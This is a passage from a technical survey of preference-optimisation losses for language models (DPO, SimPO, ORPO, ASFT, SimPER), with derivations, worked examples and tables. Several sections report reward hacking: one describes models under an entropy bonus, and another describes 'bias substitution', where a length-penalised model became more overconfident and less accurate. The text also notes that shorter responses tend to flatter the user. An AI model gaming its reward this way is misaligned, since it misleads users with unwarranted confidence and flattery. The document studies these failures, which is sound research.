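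Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured both effects by training Qwen3-4B on a preference dataset called HelpSteer3. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. To predict how far the policy moves, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once its weight drops below a tolerance t. This tolerance stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−β·gap) equal to t gives

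gap = (1/β) × log( β/t − 1 )

If β is at most 2t, the weight is below the tolerance from the start and the policy barely moves. The gap peaks at about β = 4.6t, then declines because fitting the same preference takes fewer nats when β is larger. The table uses t = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate.

| β | Predicted gap, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.0012 or less | 0% |
| 0.002 | 91% |
| 0.0028 | 100% |
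| 0.01 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

The training runs followed this shape. Divergence from the reference model was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov estimated t from the same runs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made before the runs. The peak would also move with the learning rate and the length of training, so 0.0028 is not a general recommendation. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW hide much of the effect, except when β is very small.

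The DPO loss depends on β·gap, so a small gap with a large β can give the same loss as a large gap with a small β. Monitoring the loss alone may therefore not reveal large differences between runs. Two runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, had almost identical validation losses, but their divergence from the reference model differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates by about 14 percentage points.

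Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and shifting it so that a gap of zero gives a loss of zero:

loss = (1/β) × log( (1 + e^(−β·gap)) / 2 )

For any positive β, this loss has the same minimum as DPO, but it weights each pair by σ(−β·gap), without DPO's extra factor of β. Its values are also easier to compare across β. For the example pair's gap of 3, the DPO loss is 0.554 at β = 0.1 and 0.678 at β = 0.01, while the new loss is −1.39 and −1.49. As β approaches zero, the new loss approaches −gap/2, which falls by 1/2 for each extra nat and has no lower limit. Training at β = 0 was less stable than at any positive value.

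The new loss doesn't produce better models than DPO with a suitable learning rate, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it does. With plain gradient descent, the two losses give the same updates once the learning rate is rescaled by β. Eight paired runs showed no statistically significant difference between them on two benchmarks. All the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

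Kruzhilov shows that the preference scale β equals the penalty weight divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, so doubling both leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Developers therefore can't recover the penalty weight from β without fixing the units of reward. Developers comparing values of β should retune the learning rate for each one and record the raw gap and the divergence from the reference model alongside the loss.

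## Scoring by length-normalised log-probability

The log-ratio score relies on the reference model to offset the effect of a response's length. Without a reference model, a developer can divide log π by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised log-probability.

### How dividing by length changes the order

Since an extra token can never raise log π, length alone can determine which response scores higher. If every token has a probability of 0.5, log π is −6.9 for a 10-token response and −13.9 for a 20-token response, which makes the longer one 1,024 times less probable. Dividing by length gives both a score of −0.69.

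On the example pair, the division reverses the order.

| Score | Chosen (20 tokens) | Rejected (10 tokens) | Gap | Preference probability, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −16 | −10 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Sum divided by length | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.550 |

Length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than 1 across responses, so the new score is not the logarithm of a probability distribution over them. For example, if a model always writes three tokens, each chosen from two options with probability 0.5, its eight possible responses have probabilities of 1/8 that add up to 1, but length-normalised probabilities of 0.5 that add up to 4. The Bradley-Terry model allows this because strengths need not add up to 1, but it matters for methods that treat the normalised values as shares of a total. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that is meant to keep the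 total probability of the responses seen for a prompt steady, and uses length-normalised probabilities for stability. For the example pair, those add up to 0.82, while the actual probabilities add up to about 0.00005. Probability can therefore move to other responses even if the normalised total stays steady.

### SimPO and its target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a training method on this score, called Simple Preference Optimization. Its loss on a pair is

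loss = −log σ( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − γ )

where y₁ is the chosen response, y₂ the rejected one, |y| the number of tokens, and γ a positive constant called the target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. This is much larger than DPO's usual 0.1 because the gap is now per token. For two 20-token responses, β = 2 on the averages equals β = 0.1 on the sums, and for two 200-token responses it equals β = 0.01.

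They argue for using average log-probability because it approximates the quantity that guides generation. Beam search, which compares several partial responses during decoding, often ranks candidates this way. But their evaluations used random sampling for AlpacaEval 2 and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, for ArenaHard. Neither method compares responses by their average log-probability. The practical argument is easier to accept, because dropping the reference model cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%.

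The margin γ increases the loss and the gradient weight for every pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the example pair has β·gap = 0.4, and the margin raises its loss from 0.513 to 1.038 and its gradient weight from 0.40β to 0.65β. The score already orders this pair correctly, but the pair trains as if the order were still wrong. The loss keeps falling after β·gap passes the target margin γ, whereas IPO has a finite target for the gap.

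With the margin, the loss also no longer fits the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses with equal scores and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 0.269 chance of beating the other, which adds up to 0.538 instead of 1. Meng and colleagues liken the margin to the home advantage that some Bradley-Terry models include. But we know before the match which team is at home, whereas SimPO's margin always counts against whichever response won. If four out of five annotators prefer one response, the loss with γ = 1 is lowest at β·gap = 2.15, compared with 1.386 for the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so the margin exaggerates the preference.

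### What Meng and colleagues measured

They removed each part of the method in turn, using two versions of Mistral-7B. They trained the Base version on UltraFeedback pairs after supervised fine-tuning on open data. The Instruct version started as an existing chat model, which they trained on pairs of its own responses ranked by a separate model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| | AlpacaEval 2, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | ArenaHard, Base | ArenaHard, Instruct |
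|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| No margin (γ = 0) | 16.8% | 30.9% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| No length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% | 9.4% | 16.3% |

Removing length normalisation reduced performance the most, and the resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. The same β makes the sigmoid much steeper when log-probabilities are summed rather than averaged, so the size of the drop depends partly on the β used in the unnormalised runs.

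Training on summed log-probabilities produces longer text because the sum penalises length, and training has to offset that penalty when the chosen response is the longer one. In the example pair, if the rejected response stays at −10, the chosen response must average above −0.5 per token to have the higher sum, while the rejected response averages only −1.0. When the chosen response is shorter, its sum tends to be higher from the start, so training has less to correct. Over a whole dataset, the model learns to give long text high per-token probabilities.

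The measurements fit this account. On training pairs whose chosen response was shorter, the model trained without normalisation gave the chosen response the lower average log-probability. SimPO gave the chosen response the higher average at every length difference. On held-out data, the rank correlation between average log-probability and response length was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's correlation is similar to the value before preference training. DPO's suggests that subtracting the reference log-probability removes only part of the length effect.

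These correlations don't predict how long a model's responses will be. SimPO's responses were up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, and shorter in only one of four settings. SimPO's length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate in three of the four settings, but lower in Mistral-Instruct, at 32.1% against 34.8%. Meng and colleagues describe the length-controlled rate as consistently higher, and also use this to argue that SimPO barely exploits length.

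### Likelihood, order and range

A given response has a fixed length, so its score rises with π(y|x). In the example pair, each nat added to the chosen response's log-probability raises that response's score by 1/20.

The score ranks responses by their average token log-probability, so padding can raise it. For example, adding ten very predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1, to the rejected response lowers its sum from −10 to −11 but raises its average from −1.0 to −0.55, above the chosen response's −0.8. Any added token that is more predictable than the current average raises the score, even if it adds nothing useful.

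A high average doesn't imply a correct answer either. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the instruction-tuned models between 560 and 2,061. This is a reason not to read the score as a measure of quality, although the study isn't about SimPO.

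The score can't exceed zero and has no lower limit. If the example pair's rejected response stays at −1.0, raising the chosen response to a probability of 1 gives β·gap = 2 at β = 2, so with γ = 1 the value of σ in the loss is only 0.731. Reducing the loss further requires lowering the rejected response's score, which can also lower the chosen response's score because both depend on the same parameters. Meng and colleagues found that a larger γ lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses even as the share of correctly ordered held-out pairs increased. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with γ and then fell.

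Normalisation limits how much a long response can contribute to one update. Averaging keeps the logit gradient of a whole response within the √2 limit for a single position, so a pair of any length can contribute at most 2√2·β, or 5.7 at β = 2. With a summed score, the limit grows with length and reaches 141 for two 500-token responses at β = 0.1.

### Deriving the score from maximum entropy

DPO's score follows from an objective with a penalty for leaving the reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is the average of −log π over the policy's own responses:

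average of r(x, y) + α × entropy

This is equivalent to the DPO objective with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability, so the same steps lead to the score α log π(y|x).

The derivation justifies the summed log-probability, which is the version that did worst in the ablation. Çağatan and Akgün say openly that the length normalisation and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. Dividing the entropy bonus by length at the outset doesn't quite lead to SimPO either. The best policy then satisfies

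r(x, y) = (α/|y|) log π*(y|x) + α/|y| + a constant for the prompt

The term α/|y| depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel. With α = 2, it reduces the example pair's reward gap from 0.4 to 0.3, but it has little effect for responses of several hundred tokens.

Çağatan and Akgün then tried the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores new responses from the policy. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and divided the bonus by length because the policy could otherwise increase it by writing longer responses. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models showed reward hacking, while the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model worked well. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model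 never beat its fine-tuned starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

They attribute the difference to how each term responds when the policy drifts. The penalty grows with distance from the reference model and pulls the policy back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable, which encourages further drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented the failure in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each configuration was run only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

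SimPO trains on fixed pairs, so these failures don't carry over to it directly. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's margin stands in for the reference model. When they trained the smallest Pythia model, the reference model's contribution to the DPO gap stayed within a narrow range. But they plotted averages over batches, which vary much less than individual pairs. Yang and colleagues found a wide spread between pairs, which suggests that no single constant could replace the reference model for each pair. *RainbowPO* (2024) offers some indirect support for Çağatan and Akgün's idea, since it found no benefit from tuning a margin when the loss kept a reference model.

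### Normalising while keeping the reference model

A developer can also divide each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. In the example pair, the chosen response gained 4 nats over 20 tokens and the rejected response gained 1 nat over 10, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.1. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this score because the summed gap grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length. It sets β = 5, which gives the pair a preference probability of 0.622. *RainbowPO* found that normalised DPO wrote consistently shorter responses than ordinary DPO, regardless of β, and attributes this to the factor 1/|y| in the gradient.

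Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the normalised log-ratio but also subtract a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, then divide the result by a scale between 1/2 and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt. A larger scale makes the loss less sensitive on prompts where the preferences look noisy. To fit the network, they first train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compare each policy's gaps on the remaining prompts with the annotators' margins.

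Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separate the effects of normalisation and the learned scale. The table gives win rates against DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by a reward model. All four versions include the margin.

| | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio, constant scale | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Summed log-ratio, learned scale | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Normalised log-ratio, constant scale | 62.00% | 56.56% |
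| Normalised log-ratio, learned scale | 68.00% | 65.31% |

The 800-prompt results are the better test because Khorasani and colleagues selected their final version on the other set. Normalisation alone added 1.8 points there and the learned scale alone added 1.1, but together they added 10.6. One possible reason, the paper suggests, is that summed scores let the network assign a larger scale to a prompt merely because its responses vary more in length, a distortion that normalising removes. On AlpacaEval, the combined method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.62%, against 17.83% with a constant scale. Each version had a single training run, and the 95% intervals on the 800 prompts are about three points either way, so the small separate effects could be noise, though the combined effect is less likely to be.

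Other results are evidence against normalising. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight, and adding length normalisation significantly lowered the method's scores on MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The paper attributes this to the normalised objective maximising average reward per token at the expense of total reward. It also notes that normalising lowers the effective β, so the change affects more than the treatment of length. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats normalisation as an aid to stability, and reports that even without normalisation its method beats the baselines.

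A summed score without a reference model doesn't always produce long text either. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) uses such a score, trains on a third "gold" response alongside each pair, and reports no problem with verbosity. The gold response may prevent the failure Meng and colleagues saw, because it gives the policy a fixed example to imitate.

### Where the pressure goes when length is controlled

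Controlling length can make another fault worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
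| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which the model stops exploiting one feature of the reward and exploits a correlated one instead. Cutting hedges shortens a response and can raise its reward, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

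Length is also linked to flattery. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. The responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a preference for brevity could favour agreement.

SimPO divides a score by length instead of subtracting a penalty during reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that the same substitution occurs with it. But Lamparth and colleagues count SimPO among the methods for reducing length bias, and none of the 30 works they surveyed reports enough evidence to rule substitution out. They prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't rule it out, even if the true rewards are known, because the trained policy writes different responses. Developers would have to measure confidence and flattery, as well as length, in the policy's own output.

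Corrections for length bias can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published adjustment that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the four strongest reward models then favoured shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports overcorrection in reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias.

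### When length reflects quality

Removing every link between length and preference would be a mistake if people have good reasons to want longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges this in its discussion of limitations. People tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and users sometimes ask for detail.

Length normalisation removes the disadvantage that longer responses have simply because they have more tokens, but it doesn't change the preference labels. If annotators prefer fuller answers, the chosen responses will tend to be longer, and training will still favour them. The same is true if annotators prefer padding, so normalisation can't correct a bias in the data.

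The main drawback of length normalisation is that it dilutes differences confined to a few tokens. Suppose two 200-token solutions to a maths problem differ in one digit, and the policy gives the correct digit a log-probability 5 nats higher. The summed gap is 5, but the normalised gap is 0.025. With β = 0.1 on the sum, the gradient weight on that digit is 0.038. With β = 2 on the average and no margin, it is 0.005, nearly eight times smaller. This dilution may contribute to SimPO's drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 46.3% to 31.5% for the Llama-3 base version and from 68.7% to 50.7% for the chat version. It can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also lowered the chat version's accuracy, to 49.8%.

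The case for normalising by length is strongest when the score has no reference model and the two responses often differ in length. With a reference model, subtracting the reference log-probability already removes part of the length effect, and the evidence for also dividing by length is mixed. If one wrong step decides which response is better, a summed score gives that step more influence than a normalised score does.

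## Scoring by log-odds

The length-normalised log-probability can't exceed zero, so a response that is already likely under the policy has little room to score higher. The log-odds score removes this ceiling:

s = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the response is. The odds, p/(1 − p), serve as the strength in the original form of the Bradley-Terry model.

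| p | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −4.595 |
| 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 4.595 |

The score ranks responses in the same order as p because its derivative with respect to p, 1/(p(1 − p)), is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. It is unbounded in both directions. For small p it nearly equals log p, but the gap between them grows as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.10 to log p but 2.40 to the log-odds.

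### Which probability to use

A developer can use either the probability of the whole response or its mean token probability, and this choice matters more than the transformation. The table gives the scores for the example pair, with β = 1.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | −16 | −10 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Log-odds of π | −15.9999999 | −9.99995 | −6.00005 | 0.002 |
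| Log of mean token probability | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| Log-odds of mean token probability | −0.203 | −0.541 | 0.338 | 0.584 |

The chosen response has a probability of e^−16, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Its odds exceed this by only one part in ten million, so its log-odds are almost equal to log π. The difference is even smaller for most real responses, which are longer and less probable. Scoring whole responses by log-odds therefore penalizes length just as log π does.

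The mean token probabilities, 0.449 and 0.368, are large enough for the log-odds transformation to matter. It widens the gap between the two scores from 0.2 to 0.338 but keeps the order that length normalisation gives. As with length normalisation, padding a response with predictable tokens raises its score.

### Odds Ratio Preference Optimization

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, built a training method on the log-odds of the mean token probability. Writing p₁ for the chosen response and p₂ for the rejected one, the loss of Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is

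loss = −log p₁ − λ log σ( log( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂/(1 − p₂) ) )

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, averaged over tokens. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss with β = 1, and λ sets its weight.

Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not to. This is true when the odds are computed from the probability of the whole response, but not when they are computed from the mean token probability. The chosen response in the example pair has odds of 0.816, which would mean that the model produces it 45% of the time, but the model actually produces it about once in nine million attempts.

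ORPO combines the fine-tuning loss with a log-odds penalty because fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses alone also made rejected responses more likely, sometimes more likely than the chosen ones. Both kinds of response share the style of a dialogue, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalise the rejected one. Since ORPO adds the penalty during fine-tuning, it needs neither a separate fine-tuning stage nor a reference model, and it takes half as many forward passes per batch as DPO.

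With λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning. The example pair has a loss of 0.8 + 0.054 = 0.854. The fine-tuning term pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability with a strength of 1. The preference term adds 0.076 to this and pushes down the rejected response's average log-probability with a strength of 0.066.

Hong and colleagues also tried larger weights on Mistral-7B. At λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones didn't become less likely. At 0.5, the two moved in opposite directions. At 1, both became less likely as the margin between them grew, which often happens with DPO. The fine-tuning term therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. In an OPT-350M run with λ = 1, only the rejected responses became less likely, which suggests that the safe range for λ depends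 on the model and data.

### Odds or a plain ratio

DPO and SimPO compare logarithms of probabilities, but Hong and colleagues give a reason to compare log-odds instead. They drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1, plotted the gap between the two scores in each pair, and found that the gaps were more spread out for log-odds. The standard deviation of the gaps works out at 2.57 for log-odds, 1.41 for plain logarithms, and 0.28 for logarithms multiplied by β = 0.2.

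A narrower score needs more extreme probabilities to reach the same loss. Suppose the chosen response stays at 0.449 and training aims for a preference probability of 0.8. The rejected response then has to fall from 0.368 to the following values:

| Score | Required p₂ |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, β = 1 | 0.169 |
| log p, β = 1 | 0.112 |
| log p, β = 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| log p, β = 2 | 0.225 |

Hong and colleagues worry that a plain ratio would suppress the tokens of rejected responses too strongly while the model is still learning the domain, which would damage its text. Their ablation on UltraFeedback supports this. With a plain ratio, the log-probabilities of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, while with odds this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

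The last row of the table weakens the argument, though, because the plain logarithm is gentler than log-odds at β = 2, which is in SimPO's recommended range. The ablation used the same hyperparameters for both scores, so it can't separate the effect of odds from the effect of scale.

The score log p can't exceed 0, and changing β doesn't remove this ceiling. If the rejected response has probability 0.368 and β = 1, the preference probability can't exceed 0.731. With log-odds as the score, it reaches 0.8 when the chosen response's probability rises to 0.70.

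### The factor 1/(1 − p)

The log-odds can be written as log p − log(1 − p). A small increase in log p raises p by p times as much, so

derivative of log-odds with respect to log p = 1 + p/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p)

The factor is 1.8 for the chosen response in the example pair and 1.6 for the rejected one. It is 10 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.99. The gradient of ORPO's preference term, before multiplying by λ, is

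−σ(−gap) × [ (gradient of log p₁)/(1 − p₁) − (gradient of log p₂)/(1 − p₂) ]

The gradient formula in the main text of *ORPO* is missing the minus sign at the front, so a developer who codes the gradient by hand from it would train the model in the wrong direction. Software that differentiates the loss automatically is unaffected. The factor also amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is high, not when it is low, as Hong and colleagues write.

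The loss corrects rejected responses most strongly when the model gives them high probability. If the rejected response had a mean token probability of 0.9 and the chosen one stayed at 0.449, the loss would push the rejected response's average log-probability down with a strength of 9.2 and the chosen one's up with a strength of 1.7. When the chosen response has high probability, the weight σ(−gap) shrinks as the factor 1/(1 − p₁) grows. With the rejected response at 0.368, the push on the chosen one approaches 0.58 as p₁ approaches 1.

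These figures look alarming for very confident responses, but the softmax cancels the factor, much as it cancels 1/π for the score log π. For a single token, the log-odds equal the token's own logit minus a term that depends only on the other logits. The derivative with respect to its own logit is therefore exactly 1, whatever the probability. For a longer response, let q be the probability of each token. The derivatives with respect to the tokens' own logits then add up to

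(average of 1 − q) / (1 − p)

The log-odds score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by 1/(1 − p). This factor keeps the gradient from fading as the response becomes confident, without making it explode at the logits. The derivatives with respect to the logits of the response's tokens add up to (1 − a)/(1 − p), where a is the ordinary average of the token probabilities. This sum can't exceed 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the derivatives add up to 1 for log-odds and only 0.1 for log p.

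Rounding is a more practical danger. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any p above about 0.998 rounds to 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. Computing 1 − p in higher precision avoids this.

### Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning

Wang and colleagues use log-odds differently in their method, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT). They apply σ to each response's score separately, which returns the original probability:

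σ( log( p/(1 − p) ) ) = 1 / ( 1 + (1 − p)/p ) = p

With s₁ and s₂ as the log-odds of the two responses, the preference loss becomes

−log σ(s₁) − log σ(−s₂) = −log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)

The log-odds drop out, leaving the standard loss for a classifier that treats p as the probability that a response is good. The first term repeats the supervised fine-tuning loss, which ASFT also includes separately, so the full loss is −(1 + λ) log p₁ − λ log(1 − p₂). Wang and colleagues write λ as β and set it to 0.1, but it multiplies the loss, not the score.

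This pointwise loss is not a Bradley-Terry loss, because it depends on more than the log-odds gap. Adding 1 to both log-odds in the example pair leaves ORPO's preference loss at 0.538 but raises ASFT's from 1.259 to 1.321. The two losses also have different optima when annotators disagree. If four out of five annotators prefer one response, ASFT's preference loss is lowest at p = 0.8 for that response and p = 0.2 for the other. The log-odds gap is then 2.77, twice the Bradley-Terry optimum. The Bradley-Terry formula would predict a preference probability of 0.94 from that gap, instead of 0.8.

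The choice of p matters even more in ASFT than in ORPO. Wang and colleagues' formulas and sample code don't divide by length, but a later comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), lists ASFT among the length-normalised methods. With whole-response probabilities, the rejected response in the example pair contributes only 0.00005 to the loss and its gradient is just as small, so ASFT would be supervised fine-tuning with almost no preference signal.

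Wang and colleagues prefer ASFT because its derivatives with respect to the probabilities, −1/p₁ and 1/(1 − p₂), adjust to whichever response needs more correction. This claim also holds at the logits, which is worth checking because derivatives with respect to probabilities can mislead. The table shows the sum of the pushes on the tokens' own logits, assuming that every token in both responses has the same probability, that β = 1, and that there is no fine-tuning term.

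| Token probability | Bradley-Terry with log p: chosen up, rejected down | Bradley-Terry with log-odds: chosen up, rejected down | ASFT: chosen up, rejected down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.495, 0.495 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |

When both responses are unlikely, ASFT mostly raises the probability of the chosen one and barely changes that of the rejected one, which limits needless suppression. When both are likely, it mostly lowers the probability of the rejected one. Wang and colleagues also criticize Bradley-Terry training for stalling when both responses are likely. The table shows this problem for log p but not for log-odds, so a developer can fix it by switching to log-odds and keeping the Bradley-Terry model.

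### How the losses are related

Gorbatovski and colleagues derive an exact relation between the two preference losses:

ORPO preference loss = ASFT preference loss + log( p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) )

This identity holds if both losses use the same p, strictly between 0 and 1, and neither multiplies the log-odds by a constant. Suppose two coins land heads independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. ASFT's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the first lands heads and the second tails. ORPO's loss uses the same probability, conditional on exactly one coin landing heads. The added term is the logarithm of the probability that exactly one lands heads, so it can't be positive, and ORPO's loss never exceeds ASFT's. For the example pair, ORPO's loss is 1.259 − 0.720 = 0.538, up to rounding. In the full losses, λ multiplies the added term.

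Minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's only in the limit where ASFT's loss approaches zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this conclusion without the restriction. But moving p₁ from 0.1 to 0.5 and p₂ from 0.01 to 0.4, for example, lowers ASFT's preference loss from 2.31 to 1.20 and raises ORPO's from 0.09 to 0.51.

They also suggest that the separate fine-tuning term may be redundant, because both preference losses already contain −log p₁. This is right for ASFT, but in ORPO the added term largely cancels −log p₁ when both probabilities are small, so a pair with p₁ = 0.1 can have a loss of only 0.09. ORPO's preference loss alone therefore doesn't keep the chosen response likely. In their experiments, both methods nevertheless did better with a separate fine-tuning stage first and no fine-tuning term afterwards, perhaps because the policy then starts from a good position.

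For these experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by β, as DPO does with its score. When β is not 1, σ no longer returns p and the identity fails. They prove that as β approaches zero, the gradients of the two preference losses come to point in the same direction, because every σ in them approaches 1/2. The proof holds the policy fixed, but over a long training run the scores can grow enough to offset a small β, and the losses can differ again.

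*RainbowPO* links ORPO to length-normalised scores instead. Let Δ be the gap in length-normalised log-probability, log p₁ − log p₂. Then

ORPO preference loss ≤ −log σ( Δ / (1 − p₂) )

The right side is SimPO's loss without a margin, with 1/(1 − p₂) in place of β. The inequality follows from the gradient factor 1/(1 − p), which is the rate at which the log-odds rise with log p. This rate starts at 1/(1 − p₂) and increases as log p rises from the rejected response's value to the chosen one's, so the log-odds gap is at least Δ/(1 − p₂). In the example pair, this lower bound is 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.316, and the actual gap is 0.338. The corresponding upper bound on the loss is 0.547, and the actual loss is 0.538.

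*RainbowPO* assumes that Δ isn't negative, but the inequality holds without this assumption. The log-odds curve bends upwards plotted against log p, so it lies above its tangent at p₂ on both sides of that point. The bound is close when the two probabilities are similar and can be very loose otherwise. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.9, the bound is 45, while the actual loss is 6.8.

The scale 1/(1 − p₂) also falls towards 1 during training as the rejected response becomes less likely. If both responses have small mean token probabilities, ORPO's preference term is nearly the same as a length-normalised loss on log-probabilities with β = 1 and no margin.

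## Building a bounded score

The log-odds score is unbounded in both directions. Exponentiating the length-normalised log-probability instead gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is always between 0 and 1. SimPER uses this as its score, AlphaPO uses a family of scores that includes it, and LMPO uses it in a margin. Bounded-DPO keeps DPO's log-ratio but limits how much lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss.

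### SimPER

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, train on the loss

loss = −p₁ + p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the mean token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The name refers to perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which equals 1/p. The loss has no β, no margin and no reference model. The example pair has mean token probabilities of 0.449 and 0.368, so its gap is 0.081 and its loss is −0.081.

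The score rises with likelihood, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

Training therefore pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up with strength p₁ and pushes the rejected response's down with strength p₂. The table compares these strengths with SimPO's at β = 2 and γ = 1.

| p₁ and p₂ | SimPER: chosen up, rejected down | SimPO: chosen up, rejected down |
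|---|---|---|
| 0.449 and 0.368 (the example pair) | 0.449, 0.368 | 1.29, 1.29 |
| 0.449 and 0.01 | 0.449, 0.01 | 0.003, 0.003 |
| 0.01 and 0.368 | 0.01, 0.368 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Like any method whose score flattens near zero, SimPER almost stops lowering the probability of a rejected response that is already unlikely, and does little to raise the probability of an unlikely chosen one. SimPO always pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, and both pushes nearly vanish once the pair is well ordered.

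The balance between the pushes affects whether the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two average log-probabilities. A small gradient step on one pair raises the chosen response's likelihood only if

p₁/p₂ > g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²

For SimPO the left side is 1. For SimPER it is 1.22 on the example pair, 45 in the second row and 0.03 in the third. SimPER therefore makes the chosen response less likely to lose likelihood when the pair is already in the right order, and more likely to when the policy strongly favours the rejected response. When training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Xiao and colleagues found that chosen responses lost less likelihood with SimPER than with SimPO at any of the settings they plotted. They attribute this to the 1/p in SimPO's derivative, which the softmax cancels, but the ratio p₁/p₂ doesn't depend on that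 factor.

### What the linear loss does

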